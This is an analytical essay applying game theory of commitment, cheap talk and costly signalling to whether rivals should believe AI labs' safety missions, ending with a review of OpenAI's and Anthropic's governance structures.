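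A little doubt about what the leader will do also restores the commitment. Suppose the follower thinks that a leader who intends to play S has a 2% chance of playing C by mistake. If reports are 99% accurate, a report of C is about twice as likely to be true as false, so she acts on it, and the leader has good reason to play S. Bagwell's result therefore requires a follower who trusts the leader's plan more than what she observes, and few competitors are likely to be that sure of a lab's mission.

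A related difficulty arises when observing the leader is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost makes the payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. A follower who was sure of the leader's move wouldn't incur that cost to check it, so the leader would have no reason to keep to it. This result also weakens under other assumptions. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that commitment can keep its full value in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. A competitor can read a lab's charter with almost no effort, but finding out how the lab applies it could take a good deal.

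### An experiment with unreliable reports

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University with payoffs similar to his. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the report on the outside would be true. Followers read the report and chose their own move before opening the envelope. Everyone had a new partner each round.

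| Accuracy of reports | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When reports of their moves were 99% accurate, leaders used their advantage more by the end than leaders whose moves were fully visible. Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders with fully visible moves had become bored and switched for variety. In the versions where reports could be wrong, followers who received a report of S played C in only 16 of 212 cases. Followers mostly believed the reports, and leaders learned this.

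This is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. But most leaders in the 90% versions began by playing C. In the ten-round version, all eight leaders who began with C switched to S in the second round, but several leaders then went back to C, and play settled only from about the eighth round. AI companies may face a decision about a given rival's mission only once or twice, so the first rounds could be a better guide to their behavior. The participants also knew exactly how reliable the reports were, because the experimenters produced them, whereas competitors get much of their information about a lab from the lab itself.

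### Returning to profit after the rival has responded

Even a contract that everyone can read may fail if the parties can change it. Suppose the rival in the output example has seen the bonus of 15 and built a plant that makes 15 units and can't be altered. With the bonus in force, the manager would make 30 units and the firm would earn 450. If the manager is due 50 of this, the owner keeps 400.

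The owner now proposes to scrap the bonus and pay the manager 60 to maximise profit. The manager makes 22.5 units and the firm earns about 506, of which the owner keeps about 446. The owner and manager are both better off, so they sign. A rival that expects this won't build the small plant, and the two firms will go back to making 20 units and earning 400 each.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why the problem is general. A contract changes a rival's behaviour by making the agent willing to do something that the owner would rather avoid when the time comes. If that time comes, the owner and agent can gain by rewriting the contract, and if nothing stops them, the contract has no strategic effect. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment, which a firm can't undo by signing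 a new document. After reviewing the replies to Katz and Bagwell, Ritz concluded that observability might be less of a problem than the original criticism suggested, but that the absence of renegotiation remained crucial.

A mission of restraint creates the same temptation. In the example of two labs whose speeds are strategic complements, one lab's mission led it to choose a speed of 16, and its rival slowed from 20 to 18. If the rival then couldn't speed up again, the first lab's owners could raise their payoff from 48 to 52.5 by abandoning the mission and choosing 19.

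If the firm in the output example drops its bonus, its rival's profit rises from 225 to about 338, whereas the rival's payoff in the lab example falls from 66 to 45 if the lab drops its restraint. Competitors who have slowed down in response to a lab's mission would therefore like to hold the lab to it if they could.

### What can stop a renegotiation

Private information can prevent the parties from agreeing on a change that would benefit both. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor from entering the market. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will renegotiate after entry, so the contract does not deter the competitor. But suppose the firm privately learns something about its business after entry and then asks for terms that would let it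 produce less. If the workers always agreed, the firm might ask even when it had no need to. The workers may therefore have to refuse, so the contract can still commit the firm to the excessive output that threatens the competitor.

Another obstacle Gerratana and Koçkesen identify is that the other party to the contract can't see what the rival has done. Their example resembles the $6 bargaining game. Suppose the responder signs a contract to pay a backer $1.50 if she accepts any offer and nothing if she rejects it. She would then reject $1 and accept $5, so the proposer offers $5 and she keeps $3.50.

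If the proposer offered $1 anyway, the responder and the backer would both gain from a new deal in which she paid him, say, 50 cents for permission to accept. But the backer sees only whether she accepts, not what the proposer offered. After an offer of $5, she could save a dollar by claiming the offer was $1 and paying him 50 cents instead of $1.50. He therefore insists on $1.50, and her threat to reject $1 remains credible.

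A board or trustee who can't check management's account of what competitors are doing might be right to refuse a change for the same reason. But such ignorance doesn't always prevent renegotiation. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, the parties renegotiate successfully even though one of them can't see the rival's move.

Firms may also announce a contract publicly and then amend it in secret, which is probably closer to the position of a company with a public charter and private board meetings. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models this case with agents who learn something private after any renegotiation and can then quit. In the model, the original announcement can still have some strategic effect, depending on whether the agents' choices are strategic complements or substitutes and whether a rival's actions directly help or harm the owner.

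Giving a veto to someone outside the bargain is a more direct protection. When the firm in the output example drops its bonus, total output falls from 45 units to 37.5 and consumer surplus falls by about 309, while the owner and manager together gain 56. If customers could block the change, the owner and manager couldn't pay them enough to consent.

The veto does little good if its holder cares only about money, like the third party to Schelling's house bet, who would release the buyer for a modest sum. It works better if the holder values the mission or can't accept compensation for waiving the veto. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1993 model by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo in which the parties can't transfer payoffs to each other, and contracts keep some of their strategic effect even though the parties can renegotiate.

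### "I will if you will"

A firm may be willing to restrain itself only if its rivals do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, a conditional promise can persuade a rival to pace where an unconditional one would fail, because the firms can watch each other and respond over time. If each firm must act before seeing what the other does, the wording of a conditional commitment matters a great deal.

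*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how such promises can go wrong. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or neither does. Similarly, two labs that each promised to pause if the other paused could both keep their word without either pausing.

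The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its action. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by hiring someone else.

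The owners who faced a prisoner's dilemma over sales bonuses could use the same device. Each would adopt the rule "offer no bonus if the rival has adopted this rule, and otherwise offer 12 per unit". If both adopt it, each earns 400, but an owner who does anything else triggers the rival's bonus and earns at most 288. The rule therefore removes the gain from cheating that would undermine a simple agreement to drop the bonuses.

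Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with a finite number of moves, conditional commitments can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if the other tried to minimize their payoff. In their construction, each player submits a proposed joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two proposals match, the fractional part of the sum of the random numbers selects an outcome from the plan. Neither player can bias this lottery alone. If the proposals differ, both play their fallback moves, which they have chosen to minimize the other player's payoff. Players can also decline to commit.

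These commitments can sustain unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In the bonus game, each owner can secure 288, so the theorem covers both the even split of 400 each and a lottery that gives one owner an average of about 437 and the other 288. The players have to coordinate on one plan from an enormous number of possibilities, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that they would need to talk first and then sign a contract. The commitments don't necessarily benefit outsiders. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, for example, they may all end up charging the monopoly price.

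The theorem also assumes that each side's commitment can respond to the other's true commitment. Suppose an owner in the bonus game says it has adopted the conditional rule but secretly offers a bonus. If the rival doesn't detect this before setting its own bonus, the cheat earns 448 and the rival 256. If the rival does detect it, the cheat earns 288. Cheating is more profitable than following the rule unless the chance of detection is at least 30%. Each side needs to be able to verify the other's rule, because otherwise it risks being the only one to hold back.

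Kalai and colleagues leave open what players can achieve with commitments that others can only partly see. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), also raises the question of whether some members of a group of three or more could make commitments that only their allies can see. Private information is a further complication, since a lab may not want to reveal how advanced its systems are unless its rivals do too. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to computer agents that can inspect one another and reveal what they know on agreed conditions, but companies are much harder to inspect than computer programs.

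### Four questions to ask about a mission

These results suggest four questions about any mission that is supposed to influence competitors.

- Who can see it? Rivals need to know how the mission affects decisions as well as how the firm words it. Occasional errors do limited harm if rivals act on what they see, but a conditional promise requires each side to be able to check the other's.
- Who can change it? The relevant people are those whose consent a change requires after rivals have responded. If all of them would gain from dropping the mission, rivals should expect them to drop it.
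- Who can enforce it? Someone must have both the power to object and a reason to use it. Customers, the public or rivals who have slowed down may have the reason but not the power.
- What does breaking it cost? The cost has to exceed what the firm would gain at the moment of greatest temptation. In the output example, a penalty of 40 would not protect the bonus, because scrapping it is worth 56, and a penalty of 60 would protect it only if the person entitled to collect the money refused to settle for less.

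## When rivals should believe a stated mission

Economists can model a lab's mission as a message to a competitor that is deciding how fast to go. The lab (the sender) knows whether it is sincere, meaning that its leaders will give up some profit for safety, but the competitor (the receiver) does not. Suppose for now that the mission is cheap talk, so any lab can adopt one and later ignore it without losing anything.

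### What talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that talk can be informative even when the two sides want somewhat different things, but that the sender will then reveal only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a rival is deciding how large to make a joint safety project with a lab. The lab's seriousness about safety is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the lab knows it. The rival wants the project's size to match that number. The lab wants it 10 points larger, because the rival will pay most of the cost, but doesn't want a project much larger than that.

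The lab can't credibly give an exact figure. If the rival took the figure at face value, the lab would add 10, and a rival who expected this would subtract 10. But it can credibly tell the rival whether the number is above or below 30. The rival responds to "below" with a project of size 15 and to "above" with one of size 65. A lab at exactly 30 wants a project of size 40, which is 25 away from both. Every lab below 30 prefers 15 and every lab above 30 prefers 65, so none has a reason to lie.

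The lab could credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges if it wanted only 1 extra point, but it could convey nothing if it wanted 25 or more. A vague mission is therefore not necessarily a sign of bad faith, because rivals might not believe a more precise one even from a sincere lab.

These models also always have an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender, so the sender might as well babble. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find this implausible among people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

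### Two tests of a promise

The economist Joseph Farrell argued that a promise is credible if it is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects others to believe it will want to keep it. Robert Aumann thought a promise should also be self-signalling, meaning that a speaker who doesn't plan to keep it would not want others to believe it.

When two friends want to eat together, "I'm going to the Italian place" passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, because the speaker does better by cheating and wants the other player to cooperate in any case. In Aumann's own example, two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits alone, and a promise to hunt the stag passes only the first test. The payoffs Farrell and Rabin give for this game could equally describe two labs.

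| Lab's payoff, rival's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Lab goes fast | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A lab that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too, because it then gets 9 instead of 8, so a promise of care is self-committing. But a lab that plans to go fast also wants a careful rival, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of lab would therefore make the promise, and the rival should be careful only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the lab will be.

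This problem is worse for a lab that wants its rivals to slow down. In the earlier race between two labs whose speeds are strategic complements, a rival that believes the lab's stated mission slows from 20 to 18. Leaving aside the value the lab puts on the mission, its payoff is then 48 if it is sincere and 52.5 if it is pretending. Both payoffs exceed the 40 it would get if the rival expected no restraint, so a sincere lab and an insincere one would both profess a mission, and the rival learns nothing from hearing it. The promise isn't self-committing either, because an insincere lab would gain by breaking it once the rival had slowed down.

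If development speeds are strategic substitutes, a rival that believes a lab will show restraint speeds up. This hurts the lab whether or not it is sincere, so it would not want rivals to believe in its restraint. A lab that advertises its restraint anyway is probably addressing someone else, such as its staff or regulators.

### When both sides want to coordinate

Promises are easier to believe when an uncooperative lab would gain nothing by misleading its rival. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) illustrates this with two firms deciding whether to make an investment, such as new software, that pays off only if both make it. Investing costs each firm 90 and returns 100 if both invest. But there is a 20% chance that the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. Without communication, the second firm won't invest, because an 80% chance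 of gaining 10 doesn't make up for a 20% chance of losing 90.

Now suppose the first firm can announce its cost. If each firm's investment lowers the other's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm would rather the second firm didn't invest, so it tells the truth. The second firm can then trust an announcement of low cost, and after one, both invest and gain 9. If each firm's investment instead raises the other's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm wants the second firm to invest, so it claims to have low costs. The second firm therefore can't believe the claim, and neither invests, although investing together would now be worth 11 to each.

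By this reasoning, labs could probably believe one another about a common format for reporting accidents, if a lab that didn't intend to use it gained nothing when others did. They have much less reason to believe one another about slowing down. Rivals in the clean-technology game have the same reason to doubt a stated mission, because a firm without one earns 9 instead of 4 if it persuades its rival to adopt the technology alone.

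AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' commitments, recommends conditional commitments for steps that are too burdensome for one lab to take alone. Such a promise protects the lab but doesn't make its rivals' assurances more believable. AI Lab Watch sensibly recommends that the lab also explain how it could get assurance that all other frontier labs will take the step too.

In experiments, people sometimes keep promises that fail Aumann's test. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) had students in Barcelona play games like the one in the table, with partners drawn at random each round. Without messages, students chose the cooperative move 35% of the time. When one player could first send a written statement of intent, nearly all senders promised to cooperate, and they kept 94% of those promises. But in a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 79% of the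 time and kept only about one promise in ten, so honesty alone doesn't explain the result.

The order of events made a large difference. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, players cooperated only about half the time after a promise, with rates ranging from 7% to 100% across groups. A lab that announces restraint when its next model is already half trained is closer to this version.

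Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. According to Charness, players in their experiment announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Both players sent messages at once, which is more like an industry where every lab has a mission statement. Talk seems to help, though unreliably, when cooperation is in both sides' interests, and to do very little when each side would rather cheat.

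### Acts that cost an insincere lab more

A costly signal can persuade a rival because a sincere lab is more willing to send it than an insincere one. If 50 of 100 labs are sincere and all 100 adopt the slogan "safety first", a rival that sees a lab use the slogan should still think there is a 50% chance that the lab is sincere. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this a pooling equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same signal.

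Now suppose that 80% of sincere labs and 20% of the others take some costly step. That makes 40 sincere labs and 10 insincere ones, so a lab that takes the step has an 80% chance of being sincere. A lab that doesn't take it has a 20% chance. The general rule, due to Bayes, is

odds after the act = odds before × (share of sincere labs that act ÷ share of insincere labs that act).

The step multiplies the odds by four. A second step with the same shares would raise the probability to about 94% if the labs' decisions on the two steps were independent. But an insincere lab running a publicity campaign might well take both, in which case the second would add little. A rival that began with a belief of 10% would reach only about 31% after one step. With the payoffs in the table, a rival that started at 50% would need to see both steps, because one would raise its belief to only 80% and it requires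 87.5%.

To be credible, a step must lower an insincere lab's payoff enough to deter it from pretending. In the race example, pretending raises an insincere lab's payoff by 12.5, so it would take any step that convinced the rival and lowered its payoff by less than that.

A signal is stronger the more an insincere lab loses by sending it, compared with a sincere one. Forgone revenue is a fairly weak signal by that standard, because turning down a $100 million contract costs either kind of lab $100 million. A sincere lab minds the loss less if it thinks the work is dangerous, but an insincere lab with rich investors might treat the loss as advertising.

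Delaying a release is somewhat better evidence of sincerity. A lab that mainly wants to win loses more by waiting, because it may fall behind, while a sincere lab gets extra testing it wanted anyway. But competitors can't easily distinguish a cautious delay from a product that wasn't ready.

Admitting outside inspectors is stronger evidence of sincerity if they can see the lab's internal work and publish what they find. Inspection is mostly an inconvenience to a lab that does what it claims, but it could expose one that doesn't. An insincere lab would want to choose its own inspectors and limit what they see, so the terms of access matter more than the invitation.

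Giving up control may be the strongest signal that a lab is sincere about its mission. A lab could give outsiders who share its stated aims the power to block a release or dismiss the chief executive. A sincere lab gives up relatively little, because it expects to agree with them most of the time, while an insincere lab loses the chance to drop the mission when doing so would be most profitable. The signal works only if the lab can't take the power back.

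A lab can also signal commitment to its mission through the people it appoints. *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility Activities and Corporate Governance in Imperfectly Competitive Markets* (Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis, 2012) considers firms whose customers can't check whether they act responsibly and so rationally assume they don't. An owner can reassure customers by hiring a chief executive with a public record of responsible conduct, whose reputation would suffer if the firm cheated. Competitors could read the same record, and anyone faking it would have had to start years earlier.

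### Reputation and one late prize

A lab might hope to earn its rivals' trust by behaving well for a long time. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied two players who face the same dilemma a known number of times. In each round, both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets, say, 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. If both players know that both are selfish, they never cooperate. They will cheat in the last round because nothing follows it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

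This logic fails if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. A selfish player who cheats first reveals that he is selfish and gets nothing in later rounds, so he does better by imitating tit-for-tat until near the end. If the partner puts the chance of tit-for-tat at 10%, the paper's formula guarantees that he will imitate it while more than 52 rounds remain, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. The formula is a conservative bound, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it predicted behaviour well.

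However, the partner learns nothing about the player's character while they cooperate, because a selfish player and a genuine tit-for-tat player behave identically during this period. The partner still puts the chance of tit-for-tat at 10%. Similarly, a lab could be careful for years to protect its reputation without showing its competitors whether it was sincere.

Every round in this model has the same stakes. Suppose instead that one late round has stakes 100 times as high, as in a race whose winner takes most of the market. Cheating in that round gains an extra 50, while a good reputation is worth at most 1 in each later round. A selfish lab will therefore cheat unless more than 50 ordinary rounds remain, and if winning means it no longer needs anyone's trust, it will cheat however many remain. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, describes how someone can benefit from building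 a reputation through reliable conduct and later "cash in" on it. Competitors should therefore rely less on a lab's past restraint as such a prize gets closer.

### Staff who joined for the mission

Dropping a mission can be expensive even if no contract protects it. In Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), employees who believe in their employer's mission work for smaller bonuses. If a researcher has good enough offers elsewhere, the bonus for a successful project falls by exactly the value they place on advancing the mission.

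Suppose a success is worth $800,000 to a lab, and an ordinary employer would have to promise a researcher a $500,000 bonus for it. If the researcher values advancing the mission at $100,000, the lab needs to promise only $400,000. If the lab dropped the mission, it would have to pay the full $500,000, so the owner would benefit only if the change made each success worth more than $900,000.

Besley and Ghatak also argue that the risk of "mission drift" makes it harder to recruit motivated people and discourages those already working there. They don't model resignations, but researchers with good offers could leave and take their expertise to a competitor. Dropping the mission would then hurt the owner even if no one went to court.

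Staff can impose this penalty only if they notice that the lab has changed course and broadly agree on what the mission requires. Staff who own shares might also gain from the change. The threat of staff leaving would be weaker if AI systems took over much of the lab's research.

### One message, several audiences

A lab states the same public mission to employees, customers, investors, regulators and rivals. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make a message more or less credible to the first.

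Suppose a lab's rivals slow down if they think it is sincere about its mission, while investors prefer a lab that puts profit first. The table shows invented figures for how much each kind of lab gains if its audience judges it correctly rather than mistakes it for the other kind.

| Audience | Sincere lab | Insincere lab |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals alone | 5 | −5 |
| Investors alone | −3 | 8 |
| Both together | 2 | 3 |

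Neither rivals nor investors could trust what the lab told them in private, because an insincere lab would gain 5 by fooling rivals and a sincere one would gain 3 by fooling investors. But in public the lab has to tell both audiences the same thing, and both kinds of lab then do better by being honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

Employees are a further audience, and they accept lower pay from a sincere lab. If an insincere lab gains 4 by fooling them, its total gain from honesty falls from 3 to −1. It will then claim to be sincere, and nobody can learn anything from the public mission. Farrell and Gibbons note that an extra audience can also spoil a letter of recommendation, since the writer may be less honest if its subject will read it.

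Customers and regulators also hear a lab's public mission, so to interpret it, a rival needs a rough idea of how much the lab cares about each audience. The rival might learn more by comparing what the lab tells different audiences, such as the explanations it gives investors and regulators for a delayed release.

### How much weight to give a mission

A sceptical competitor could argue that an insincere lab would adopt a safety mission even if it had no influence on rivals. The mission attracts staff and customers and may win some goodwill from regulators, so having one is poor evidence of sincerity. A clean record adds little if an insincere lab would also behave well while waiting for a large prize. Misplaced trust can also leave a lab worse off. With the payoffs in the first table, a careful lab gets nothing if its rival goes fast, whereas it would have got 7 by going fast too.

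The sceptic is largely right that words alone aren't credible. But few missions are only words, and a rival can respond without being certain. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A mission falls between them if the lab would lose staff or control by betraying it.

A partly credible mission can also have a partial effect. In the race with strategic complements, if the rival assigns probability *p* to the lab really having the mission, the rival's best speed is 20 − 2*p*. It chooses 19 when *p* is 50% and 18.4 when *p* is 80%. A rival that ignored the mission because it might be false would stay at 20, which would be faster than its best speed.

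This reply is weaker when the rival faces an all-or-nothing choice. In the first table, for example, a belief of 80% has no more effect than one of 50%. Even in the race, the rival slows from 19 to 18.4 because of the costly act, and would have stayed at 19 if the lab had offered only a slogan.

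## The legal structures meant to hold AI labs to their missions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders some power over their decisions, which rivals should find more convincing than a mission statement alone. A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. Whether either arrangement would survive once restraint became expensive depends largely on who can change it and who can sue to enforce it.

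### What the directors of a benefit corporation owe

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding legal document) and consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) differs most clearly from an ordinary company when someone offers to buy it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could have considered those doubts.

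The duty leaves directors wide discretion in everyday decisions. The law doesn't specify how much each interest should count, so a rival can't infer a company's mission weight from its certificate. A court will uphold the directors' balance if they were informed, had no personal stake, and didn't reach a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board could pass this test whether it spent heavily on safety or very little.

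Members of the public can't sue over the balance, even if they are the stated beneficiaries. Only shareholders can, and together they must own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Going public therefore makes a suit much easier to bring. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a 2% stake was then worth about $19 billion. At the price of Anthropic's public offering that November, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

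Even a rival that had slowed down in response to Anthropic's mission could afford that. But a court might doubt that a rival could fairly represent the other shareholders, and the rival would still have to show that the board's decision was irrational. Most shareholders with the money to sue would also prefer that the company earn more.

A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Unless its certificate requires more, it need not publish the report or measure itself against an outside standard. It can also drop the benefit purpose, as Allbirds did, if its board and a majority of the shareholders' votes approve. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the votes.

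PBC status thus allows directors to give up profit for a mission but hardly obliges them to, so any stronger commitment has to come from additional arrangements the company makes.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Charter

At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI said it would pursue AI research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As a nonprofit, it had no shareholders who could vote to change its purpose, and state attorneys general could enforce its mission by acting if its leaders misused charitable assets.

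In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that included an unusual conditional commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A leading lab that believed OpenAI's promise would have less need to cut corners, because OpenAI had agreed to stop competing with it. But the promise also makes leading more attractive, since the leader would gain OpenAI's help.

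A rival has good reasons not to rely on the Charter's promise. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival's project was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The rival probably could not enforce the promise in court. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise when its investors stood to gain the most from breaking it.

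In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to take money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A cap on profits reduces the reward for winning a race, but this one was so high that it would have mattered only if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly.

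### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back.

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. All but one of the original directors left, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. So if the directors were trying to protect the mission, they probably set it back.

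Altman's dismissal is better evidence about whether a board can enforce a mission than about whether it would give up profit for safety, since the directors' stated reason was his lack of candour. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and no investor could outvote it. But it could not stop the staff, who accounted for most of the company's value, from leaving.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, motivated employees make it expensive for an owner to abandon a mission. At OpenAI, however, employees' threat to leave made it harder for the board responsible for the mission to act. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

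After these events, a competitor would have had reason to focus less on the nonprofit's formal authority and more on what Altman and his staff wanted.

### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own part of the business but no longer control it. It dropped that proposal in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and replaced its capped-profit interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%.

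The attorneys general allowed the conversion in return for several concessions. The foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the balancing that PBC law requires. A committee of the foundation's board can order safety measures, including halting a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

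This is probably the industry's best example of an outside veto at work. Investors and management both wanted looser terms, and they couldn't pay the attorneys general to agree. But the attorneys general used their position to bargain over the new structure rather than to preserve the old one, and the caps disappeared.

The rule about safety decisions also applies only if someone decides that a question is about safety. A board might treat a model's launch date as a commercial matter and weigh the shareholders' interests as usual. At first, the foundation's and the PBC's boards had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors would often have been overseeing themselves.

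Further changes are possible. Jesse Fried told Fortune in June 2026 that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard for the company to go public at a reasonable valuation.

OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission to the tax authorities. Earlier filings said the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and that the company was unconstrained by a need for financial return. The filing for 2024 dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and said the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed the missing "safely", but the new wording matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims had changed. A description on a tax form also doesn't alter a company's legal purpose. Dropping the phrase about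 financial return may be more informative, since by then OpenAI was preparing to give investors uncapped shares.

### What the verdict in Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He argued that they had betrayed its charitable mission for private gain. By then he was also a competitor, having founded the AI lab xAI.

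On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk because he had sued after the statute of limitations had expired. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to run the organisation as a charity.

The verdict therefore settles little about who can enforce a lab's mission. It doesn't change the powers of the attorneys general or rule out a donor winning such a case, and it doesn't establish that the restructuring was faithful to the mission.

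Private enforcement has a practical weakness when a lab changes its structure in stages, as OpenAI did from the 2019 subsidiary through Microsoft's investments to the 2025 public benefit corporation. A plaintiff may have little to complain about at the first stage, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting until the change is unmistakable. The trial made OpenAI's governance easier to see, because former directors testified in public that Altman had misled them.

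### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed its structure, whereas OpenAI inherited much of its own from its years as a nonprofit. Anthropic supplements its status as a public benefit corporation mainly with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect directors. The number they can elect has grown over time and is now four of seven.

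*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, so that the directors they chose have a chance to intervene. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust has been slow to use even the power it has. In October 2026, loops noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, entitled to break ties. The trust also lost one of its own trustees, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Kahn reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two open trustee positions in October.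 If trustees can move into senior jobs at the company, they are a little less independent of management than the ban on financial interests suggests.

For the first three years of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders knew that shareholders could overrule it but not exactly how. In 2023 the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, in which Anthropic's outside lawyers explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe, but Anthropic didn't publish the size of the majority required. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

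The certificate of incorporation seemed more reassuring. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reader called loops concluded that the trust's stock would last forever unless the trust chose to convert it. loops also found no shareholder override in the version in force in October 2026, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A competitor who read only the certificate would have thought the trust stronger than it was.

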